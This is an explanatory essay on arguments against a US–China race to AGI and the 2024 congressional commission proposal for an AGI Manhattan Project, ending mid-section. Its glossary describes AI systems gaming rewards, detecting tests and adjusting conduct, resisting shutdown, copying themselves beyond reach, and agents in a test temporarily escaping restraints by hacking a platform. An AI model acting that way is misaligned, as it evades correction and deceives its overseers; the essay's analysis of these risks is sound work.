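# The case against a US–China race to AGI and an AGI Manhattan Project

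## AGI, the race framing and the organisations involved

The case against a US–China race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the argument that neither country should try to build AI as capable as people before the other does, because the attempt would endanger both, including the winner. The dispute sharpened in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI Manhattan Project. This would be a state-funded crash programme to build AGI before a rival does, named after the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, answered that such a race would be suicidal. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of international relations have since developed versions of that argument in more detail. Many officials in Washington and executives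 in the AI industry reject it, often arguing that China would pull ahead if America slowed down.

### The technical terms

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess engine is a narrow system that plays chess but cannot read a contract, whereas an AGI could do both and also do the work of an engineer or a research chemist. Writers disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. The definition in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to be at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and able to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. The definition in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only "most" cognitive tasks.

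The definition of AGI matters because a race needs an agreed finish line. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived, while the 2,778 experts who answered a 2023 survey gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved considerably earlier. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the term has no clear definition, that nobody has shown AGI to be feasible, and that the vagueness helps companies raise money. The objection to the definition is still persuasive, but the doubt about feasibility has become less so, given what AI systems can do now.

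Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds at essentially all cognitive tasks. It would outperform people in physics, programming, military planning and persuasion as decisively as good chess engines now beat grandmasters. How soon it would follow AGI depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. For example, a model might find a better training method and use it to train a successor that finds a better one still. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, describes the complete version as a system that designs and develops its own successor without help. The company wrote that it had not reached that point and might never do so. A fast run of such rounds, which many writers call an intelligence explosion, could turn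 a lead of a few months into an enormous one, provided the returns do not diminish.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. A common example of failure, which Rendall and colleagues also use, is the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom fetches water exactly as ordered and floods the house. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, a training method that gives a system a numerical reward for results its trainers like. The reward is only a proxy for what the trainers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Good behaviour in training also doesn't show why a system behaves well, since many different goals could produce the same conduct under supervision and quite different conduct after release. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced systems can frequently detect when they are being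 tested and sometimes adjust what they do.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a system might have copied itself onto computers around the world, so that unplugging the data centre where it started would not stop it. The system would not have to be conscious or hostile. It would have a reason to avoid being switched off whatever its goal, because almost any goal is harder to reach after a shutdown. Campaigners sometimes use "loss of control" more loosely. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wrote on FLI's behalf that AI companies "have already lost control of their products", a few weeks after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The hack was alarming, but the agents escaped their restraints only temporarily, and loss of control in the stricter sense would be permanent.

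### What people mean by a race

Race framing means describing US and Chinese AI development as a contest with a finish line that one country must reach first. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing such a contest to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, according to a New Yorker report cited in the article, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that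 would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would hand China the lead.

So the race framing has been useful to people who want to sell something or avoid a rule. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to ask what the race is supposed to be about, because "race" can refer to at least three things.

One is ordinary commercial and technological competition, which plainly exists. Firms in both countries sell models, chips and computing services, and both governments want the world to adopt their own country's technology. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, said that winning means the world running on American technology rather than China's. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and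 military benefits. A country can lead or lag in this competition, but there is no finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race. The leader may not keep the market, either. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, observe that customers switch between models based on cost, speed and reliability, though they acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether any firm can build a durable advantage.

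In an arms race, by contrast, each side builds AI weapons and command systems because the other is building them. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has described military AI in these terms and concluded that "speed wins". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denied that such a race was under way, but warned that military competition in AI is still dangerous, partly because armed forces that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he supported his denial by saying that AI made up roughly 1% of the US defence budget and that the two militaries were really competing to get their own organisations to adopt the technology. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's requests for AI funding more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, so Scharre's point is about the level of spending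 and not its direction. Arms races also lack a finish line. Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could "win" one in a lasting sense only by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's capacity for AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission, and that politicians who talk of winning should say whether they mean this.

The race that matters most for an AGI Manhattan Project is the race to a single finish line, the first AGI. Here the line comes from an assumption: that whoever controls the first AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others. Take the assumption away and coming second costs much less, since the loser can catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by its motive. A country races to AGI if its decisions about the most advanced AI are driven mainly by the wish to get there sooner than anyone else. Such a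 country will avoid rules that slow its own developers and will try to slow its rival's. They find four beliefs behind the policy:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Controlling it while competitors do not confers a decisive strategic advantage.
- National security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is already racing, or is likely to.

Someone can accept that the United States and China compete fiercely in AI and reject every one of these except the first.

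Treating the three as one causes practical problems. People count evidence for one as evidence for another. A cheap, excellent Chinese model shows that Chinese firms compete well, but by itself it is little evidence of whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. The policies also conflict, even among people who said they were trying to win. Officials in the Biden administration who feared a Chinese AGI restricted China's access to advanced chips. Sacks, who wanted American technology everywhere, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

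In fairness to those who blur them, the three contests overlap. An AGI as powerful as its advocates expect would settle the military contest and probably the commercial one too. Arbel and Tokson partly concede this. Their claim that AI has no finish line rests on how weapons and markets have behaved in the past, but their argument about superintelligence is different. They grant that the strategic gains could be enormous, but argue that building such a system before anyone can align it would be reckless. The case against the strongest version of the race therefore has to rest on the danger and on whether the prize is real. Pointing out that "race" is a poor metaphor is not enough.

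### The Future of Life Institute and the Commission

FLI dates from May 2014. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a notice from a Cambridge University research centre with overlapping membership, lists five founding members, including the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, who still sits on the board. The institute works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, but much of its work is advocacy. It employs people to deal with Congress, American state governments, the European Union and the UN, and it also makes grants. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 it called, in an open letter, for a prohibition on developing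 superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

Two physicists, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have been the Future of Life Institute's public voices on the race. Tegmark signed the reply to the Commission, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), as the institute's president in November 2024. By September 2026 Aguirre was President and CEO, and the institute's *Our people* page lists Tegmark as Founder and Chair.

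Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 October 2000 to monitor the national security implications of trade and economic ties with China. The statute, reproduced in the Commission's *Charter*, requires an annual report by 1 December, with recommendations for Congress, the President or both. The Commission may hold hearings, take testimony and ask federal agencies for information. It cannot pass a law or set up a programme, so its proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project had no force unless Congress acted on it.

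The Commission's twelve members serve two-year terms. According to its *Fact Sheet*, the Democratic and Republican leaders in the Senate and the House pick three each, so the membership is evenly split between the parties and has some standing in both. The law calls for members with expertise in national security and US–China relations. It does not call for expertise in AI, and the eleven subjects that every report must discuss, from weapons proliferation to food safety, do not include AI by name. The Commission can still have a view on AGI, but its authority rests on knowledge of China and security policy, and much less on knowledge of whether people could control an AGI once they had built one.

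### AI in late 2026

The leading AI systems now work as agents: given a goal, they write and run code, check the results and hand parts of the job to other agents. A common measure of their ability is the length of the software tasks they can complete reliably, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic put this at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR, an independent evaluator, then found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the most that its tests could measure. AI also does a growing share of AI research. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, and it could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic acknowledges that the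 volume of code overstates the gain in productivity, and people were still much better at choosing which problems to work on. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, American companies are ahead of Chinese ones in the largest models and the most sophisticated agents, while China leads in physical AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines. By Brookings's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion in AI spending for 2026.

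### Chronology

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes *Situational Awareness*, an essay series arguing that the free world's survival depends on beating China to superintelligence.
- November 2024: The Commission recommends an AGI Manhattan Project, and on 20 November Tegmark replies for FLI.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 reasoning model on the day Trump takes office and revokes President Biden's executive order on AI.
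- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which makes "global dominance" in AI the goal.
- September 2026: At the UN, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declare that AI must stay under human control, and Trump rejects any international scheme to govern it.
- 18 November 2026: The Commission publishes its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, with a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology from chips to finished models.

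## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made the proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which it sent to Congress on 19 November 2024. The first of the report's 32 recommendations asks Congress to "establish and fund" a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the Commission voted to approve the report, and they put this recommendation among the ten they considered most important.

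### What the Commission asked for

The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These two thresholds are far apart. A system that only matched people would meet the first but not the second, which is close to superintelligence. Anyone running a funded programme would need to know which of the two they were building. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March paper by the Commission's researchers, nevertheless kept both parts of the definition.

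The first of the two specific requests was for broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress normally provides money one year at a time, which is awkward for a company deciding whether to build a data centre and power supply that will take years to finish. A multiyear contract lets a government agency commit for longer, and the company can use that commitment to borrow and build.

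The second request was for the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that gives certain government orders priority. A company that receives an order with the lower rating, DO, must generally accept it and fill it before any ordinary commercial order. DX orders take priority over both DO and commercial orders, and the Pentagon reserves them for a short list of very urgent programmes, such as nuclear missiles. A supplier must also put the same rating on its own orders for parts. If the Pentagon placed a DX order for AI servers, the manufacturer would have to fill it before its other customers' orders, and the companies that make its memory chips and cooling equipment would have to fill its orders for those parts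 first.

However, a DX rating does not create new factories. It binds companies under American jurisdiction, while the most advanced AI chips in 2024 were made in Taiwan. It also works best when few programmes have it. If everything in the AI "ecosystem" has top priority, the rating no longer helps a supplier decide which AI customer gets the next batch of chips.

The Commission did not specify a funding amount, a date, an agency to run the programme or an owner for the finished system. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story of the same day, that the proposal lacked any specific investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested the project to his colleagues, later told Axios that they had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

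### The commissioners' reasons and their own findings

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, gave Reuters two reasons for the proposal. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". He thought that energy was a serious bottleneck and that the government could help by speeding up permits for data centres, a much more modest measure than a Manhattan Project.

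Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, defended the proposal to Axios early in 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model had startled Washington. Kuiken argued that everyone was heading towards AGI anyway, so the United States had to move first. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume China's progress might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it.

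Kuiken's argument is better than Helberg's because it does not depend on knowing what Beijing intends. DeepSeek also partly supports it, since many Americans had underestimated Chinese developers. But the same reasoning would justify a crash programme in any important technology where a rival might be hiding something. To justify one for AGI, Kuiken would also need to show that a late start would be very damaging and that an early one would be reasonably safe.

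When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, and added that there were "definitely risks along the way." His answer addressed who should own a controllable AGI, but not what happens if nobody can control it, the concern on which FLI had based its reply to the Commission. Schriver expected the Trump administration to accept some regulation as things unfolded, but worried more about America being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

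The Commission's own chapter on emerging technologies gives a calmer picture. The commissioners found the two countries "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a whole, with China clearly ahead in batteries and electric vehicles. In AI, they judged that the United States led in models and total computing power, that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips, and that each side had some advantages in data. China was making rapid progress and had found some ways around export controls, but was having "mixed success" across key aspects of the AI competition.

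A country that is already ahead may still fund a crash programme to keep its lead, and the commissioners believed that whoever led in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project is odd, because the scientists who urged Roosevelt to act feared that they were already behind, whereas a country in front has some time that it could use for safety.

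### Lovely's criticism and the replies

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about the politics of AI, published a critique on the day the report came out. He mainly objected to its lack of evidence. AGI appeared only a handful of times in the report's 793 pages, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it, and nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim about China. Reuters had still printed the claim unchallenged, in a story that far more people would read. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

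Lovely also found mistakes that anyone familiar with the technology would have caught. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, which is a company, "a closed model". It describes generative models as "transmit[ting] algorithms" into text and images, apparently a garbled version of a definition by the consultancy McKinsey. He also pointed out the contradiction in the definition of AGI.

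The recommendations never mention AI safety, alignment or the evaluation of AI systems, though they do cover safety testing of consumer products and medical devices imported from China.

The episode reminded Lovely of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and was used to justify a large military build-up. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

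One reader welcomed the critique but thought it badly flawed. The reader objected that Lovely offered few references of his own, and that the most prominent, the State Council's 2017 plan, revealed little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later. The reader also thought the technical errors were irrelevant, because someone can get the names of OpenAI's products wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously and might come soon. Lovely answered that the Commission's failure to produce evidence that China was racing was fairly convincing evidence that it was not. He added that a body whose top recommendation was a militarised AI race should have had its draft checked by someone who knew that ChatGPT-3 did not exist.

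The reader was partly right about the errors. They are a good reason not to accept the recommendation on the Commission's authority, which was nearly all the Commission had offered, but they are not evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Lovely's inference from missing evidence is weaker. Finding no Chinese AGI programme would be strong evidence that none exists if the commissioners had looked hard for one, but a report that barely mentions AGI gives little sign that they did. They also receive classified briefings and can put what they learn in a classified annex. The report therefore leaves China's aims about as uncertain as before, which is still a weak basis for a wartime programme.

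### How far the analogy holds

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission and Germany had excellent physicists. But the German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists never got a reactor working. Allied investigators learned most of this from papers they captured in Strasbourg late in 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he heard that there was no German bomb. Almost everyone else kept working, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender. The Soviet Union, with the help of stolen designs, tested its own bomb four years later.

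Kuiken could use this history to argue that assuming the worst was prudent, because nobody in 1942 knew how far the Germans had got. A sceptic could reply that the project continued after its original reason disappeared, and that winning gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for only four years.

The success of a crash programme depends more on the state of the science than on the rival, because money can only speed up work that people know how to do. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) examines when a crash programme towards AGI could succeed, using the atomic bomb as its example. In 1932 the American government could have spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature for anyone to know what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as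 enriching uranium and shaping the explosives, that separate teams could work on at the same time.

Levin and Maas describe the difference in terms of a problem's "surface area", meaning how many people and resources can usefully work on it at once. Nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, and some scientific problems are like that, because they need one insight after another from a few exceptional people. Once the surface area is large enough for a huge injection of money to finish the job within several years, the field has reached what they call the "runway". They suggest six signs of it:

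- Researchers have a list of sub-problems which, once solved, would add up to AGI.
- They can estimate how much improvement a given amount of money, data or computing power will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent.
- There are several approaches to each bottleneck, so one failure does not stop the project.
- Experiments give results quickly.
- Companies and governments with inside knowledge start behaving as if AGI were within reach.

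In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field was probably not yet ready for a Manhattan Project. They noted that no AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, which suggested that rich technology companies did not believe AGI was close. They also pointed out that the Pentagon's research agency had misjudged this before, spending about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI long before anyone knew how to build it.

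By November 2024, developers could predict fairly well how a model's performance in training would improve with more computing power, and companies were spending far more than people in 2020 would have expected. But developers could not predict whether this would lead to AGI. The case that a crash programme would speed up progress is stronger now, because AI systems write most of the code at some leading companies and computers can check much of that work, which gives quick feedback.

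With alignment, by contrast, developers cannot say how much safety another billion dollars will buy, or whether the sub-problems they are working on add up to a solution. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites Anthropic's view that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. In Levin and Maas's terms, capability may well be on the runway while control is not, in which case a crash programme would mostly accelerate the dangerous part. The builders of the atomic bomb had no equivalent problem, because a bomb doesn't pursue goals of its own.

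The Manhattan Project could show that it had succeeded by detonating a bomb. AGI has no such clear test, so the people running a state programme might argue for years about whether they had finished. In November 2026 Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported how six models had performed on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked highest on its general capabilities index. By the Commission's definition AGI has therefore not arrived, although these models outperform most people at a great many tasks.

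Secrecy is the other large difference. The Manhattan Project hid its scientists at remote sites and did not tell most of its workers what their work was for. AI companies sell access to their models, and some let anyone download them. A government could still make future work secret, and Levin and Maas point out that a crash programme could covertly pay private companies instead of gathering everyone in one place. But much of the knowledge that such secrecy would be meant to protect is already in China.

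### Apollo and the Genesis Mission

Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the Commission chose the wrong precedent. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, is at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They consider American leadership in AGI vital but think it would come from using AI well across the whole economy rather than from one invention. They call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided.

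Some opponents of an AGI Manhattan Project propose following the Apollo programme instead, which was public and civilian and produced technology that other industries could use. An Apollo-style AGI programme would fund education, health care, energy, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect, and would include diplomacy with China to prevent escalation. They warn that a secret military project would make the public suspicious of AI, much as the association with weapons damaged nuclear power. It would also commit America to competing with China to build power stations and data centres, which China does very well. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

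The contrast between Apollo and the Manhattan Project is somewhat overstated. Apollo was also a race against a communist rival, with an even clearer goal than the bomb, and a Chinese official who read that America was seeking "global AI dominance" through a peaceful moonshot might not feel reassured. Kuiken treated the two projects as interchangeable because in both the government reached its goal through contracts with industry. Still, openness makes a practical difference, because foreign governments can watch a public programme and outside scientists can criticise it.

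The closest thing so far to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the White House called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and described America as being in a race for global technology dominance. The order's contents are more modest than that comparison suggests. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, federal scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform, where researchers can train models for science and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. In *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to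 Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the department describes the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research.

The order does not mention AGI or provide new money, and its implementation depends on congressional appropriations. Someone worried about a race could reasonably note that a secure federal platform for training large models would be a useful start if a president later wanted an AGI project. For now, though, the Genesis Mission is much closer to the Apollo program than to the Manhattan Project, whose name it invokes.

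### How large such a project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates what a government could achieve if it pooled the private sector's computing power and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. Manhattan Project spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo figure is NASA's whole budget, which peaked at about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion.

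They concluded that such a project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, by the end of 2027. That would be 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed and about 500 times as many as the largest run at the time of writing. They reached the figure by two routes:

- **From the budget.** They took $244 billion a year for three years, set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, and assumed that chips would get 30% better value each year. Running all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.
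- **From chip sales.** They extended the trend in the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and supposed that one project got most of the chips in America. That comes to the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

Electricity supply looked manageable. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim some of it. The original Manhattan Project had a similar claim on supplies through its "AAA" priority rating. Berg and Ho thought the project would bring forward the growth in computing power by around two years. About one of those years would come from pooling existing chips, which would make the largest project four or five times bigger without any extra money.

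They acknowledged that the estimate omits some factors. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time no matter how much money is spent. The estimate also covers only computing power, not whether the resulting model would be an AGI.

Four American companies have since announced spending of $650 billion for 2026, more than two and a half times Berg and Ho's larger budget of $244 billion a year. Not all of that pays for training, as the companies also need chips to serve their customers. But Levin and Maas defined a crash programme as effectively beyond the means of the private sector, and that part of their paper is now out of date. A government could now contribute much more by pooling chips, issuing permits and claiming priority for supplies than by adding money.

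### One project or several companies

People who worry about AI disagree about whether centralising development in a single project would help or hurt. One argument in favour is that American companies currently race each other. If that project had all the best chips and researchers, its managers could delay a risky model without losing customers to a competitor.

Security is another argument for the project. An AI company's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. If so, theft could erase an American lead overnight, which would make the race pointless even from the Commission's point of view.

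Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether to centralise AGI development but considers how it might happen and what would make it safer. The president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to control the distribution of chips and compel companies to accept government contracts. This could effectively ban the largest training runs outside the project without formal nationalisation. Lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

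The safeguards she proposes include a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, and emergency pauses that either staff or leaders could start. She also wants protected channels for dissent, and a team that estimates the probability of catastrophe separately from the people managing the risks. Most importantly, the project's leaders should keep the option of giving up the race if they find they cannot make AGI safe. They should also plan from the start how they would use AGI. She thinks it would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, provoking an attack, or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She warns that a careless project could do more damage to national security than leaving things as they are.

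The Commission's recommendation has none of these safeguards, and it might not even end the race between domestic companies, which is the main benefit of centralising. It called for contracts with several "leading" companies, and if the government paid them all to move faster, they would still be racing each other. Even a single project would have less room for caution than its supporters hope if its official purpose were to beat China, because its managers would worry about a foreign competitor instead of domestic ones.

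The chief objection is that the project would concentrate power. Chessen and Martell write that democracy depends on spreading power widely and that secret, centralised development would put it in very few hands. If an AGI could do the work of officials, soldiers and analysts, a leader would no longer need their cooperation, which is one of the ordinary checks on a leader's power. But a few unelected company executives already have much of this power, so leaving development to the market doesn't disperse it very far. The better comparison is between a state project and private companies when both are under strong oversight, although America had neither in 2024.

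A state project would also alarm other countries more than commercial development does. Levin and Maas expected restraint to collapse suddenly once governments believed that a crash programme could work. Each government would reason that its rival could also sprint to AGI, and it might start early to be safe, even if it was unsure that the science was ready. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. A public AGI Manhattan Project would show Beijing that Washington had decided to race, and it would be an obvious target for sabotage.

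Many of those who most want to beat China don't want a state project either. Babin (2026), a Republican congressman, wrote in *Trump sees the China threat* that America must do "whatever it takes" to win, but through "smart policy, not government control". In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that Americans can download and adapt cheaply. The measures it calls for are all meant for a commercial contest: a competitive American alternative, better tracking of which models companies use, and penalties for firms that illicitly extract capabilities from American systems.

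### What became of the recommendation

Two years after the recommendation, Congress had not created an AGI Manhattan Project. When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios, lawmakers were busy with a budget bill, and the commissioners were still circulating their report.

The Commission seems to have dropped the idea. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains proposals on chips, biotechnology, quantum computing and manufacturing, but no public proposal for an AGI project. Its crash programme with a deadline is "Quantum First", a national goal of achieving an advantage in quantum computing by 2030. As in the argument for an AGI race, the commissioners presumed that China was actively racing and probably hiding its best work, and they warned that being first could have irreversible consequences. They also proposed that Chinese customers should only be able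 to rent access to the more powerful exportable AI chips through the cloud. One recommendation on advanced technology is classified, so the AGI project could have reappeared there.

The 2026 report contains 30 recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), those on AI include independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models for sensitive purposes. Companies exporting advanced chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that America needed. The summary does not mention an AGI project. Schriver now chairs the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission and Kuiken is its vice chair, so a change of leadership does not explain the shift. Kuiken's priorities appear to have changed. In August 2026, he called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation,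 according to a Reuters report relayed by the Shanghai news site Guancha in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026).

Lawmakers have since become more interested in controlling advanced AI than in paying for it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The White House's "SI Force", a task force on superintelligence, has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

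## The Future of Life Institute's argument that nobody wins the race

Max Tegmark argued against a race to AGI five weeks before the Commission recommended one. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), an essay published on 13 October, he attacked the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain and hold the lead in advanced AI and then bargain from strength. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just set out a version of this strategy. Tegmark's reply to the Commission on 20 November was much shorter and angrier, but used the same reasoning.

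### "Suicide race" and "hopium war"

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. He borrows the moral from the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that the only winning move in nuclear war is not to play.

One reader replied that the winning move is an agreement, which is quite different from staying out of the race. The reader was right on Tegmark's own definition. If either side's AGI ruins both, a country that stays out only avoids causing the disaster itself, and is still ruined when its rival builds AGI.

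"Hopium", a blend of "hope" and "opium", is internet slang for wishful thinking that people use to feel better. A hopium war is a race that each side enters because it hopes to control what it builds. In the statement, Tegmark calls that hope delusional. In the essay, he writes that Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner agree that AI smarter than people could take over, and differ from him only in predicting that they will not lose control.

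### The argument in five steps

The two texts together contain this argument:

1. An AGI could do AI research, so it could improve itself, and do so very fast.
2. Nobody knows how to control or align the system that would result.
3. A race leaves no time to find out.
4. So whoever builds AGI first loses control of it, whether the builder is American or Chinese.
5. Governments race to AGI for the sake of national security. Since losing control would destroy that security, racing fails by the racer's own standard.

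Step 5 makes the argument unusual because even an official who wanted only American power would have to reject the race if the earlier steps were true. That official wouldn't need to trust China or care about anyone outside the United States. On timing, Tegmark assumes only that AGI will arrive before anyone learns to control it, so he doesn't need to predict a date.

He also thought self-interest would be enough to stop the race. The US government does not want to disempower itself by letting an American company build something uncontrollable, and the Chinese Communist Party has the same reason to restrain Chinese companies. Once each had restrained its own companies, both would want to enforce the same limits everywhere else. At a technology conference in Lisbon that autumn, he predicted that both governments would introduce safety standards, according to Web Summit's *US and China will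 intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*.

A reader of the essay found the gap in this argument. Self-interest leads to restraint only if leaders already believe that AGI would be uncontrollable. A leader who considers it a gamble might prefer the gamble to a world run by the other side, and could regulate consumer products while pursuing AGI in a secret military programme. The argument therefore depends on steps 1 and 2, and on how strongly they support step 4. Step 3 concerns how competitors behave, and the evidence on it is of a different kind.

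### Whether AGI would improve itself rapidly

In the statement, Tegmark wrote that any system better than people at general thinking would "by definition" be better at AI research, and could therefore improve and copy itself "at a terrifying rate". The first claim is true by definition if AGI means AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, since AI research is one. (Tegmark's essay defines AGI as requiring only human level, which would make it merely as good as people at AI research.) The speed doesn't follow from the definition, because AI research also takes computing power and experiments, and the easy discoveries tend to come first.

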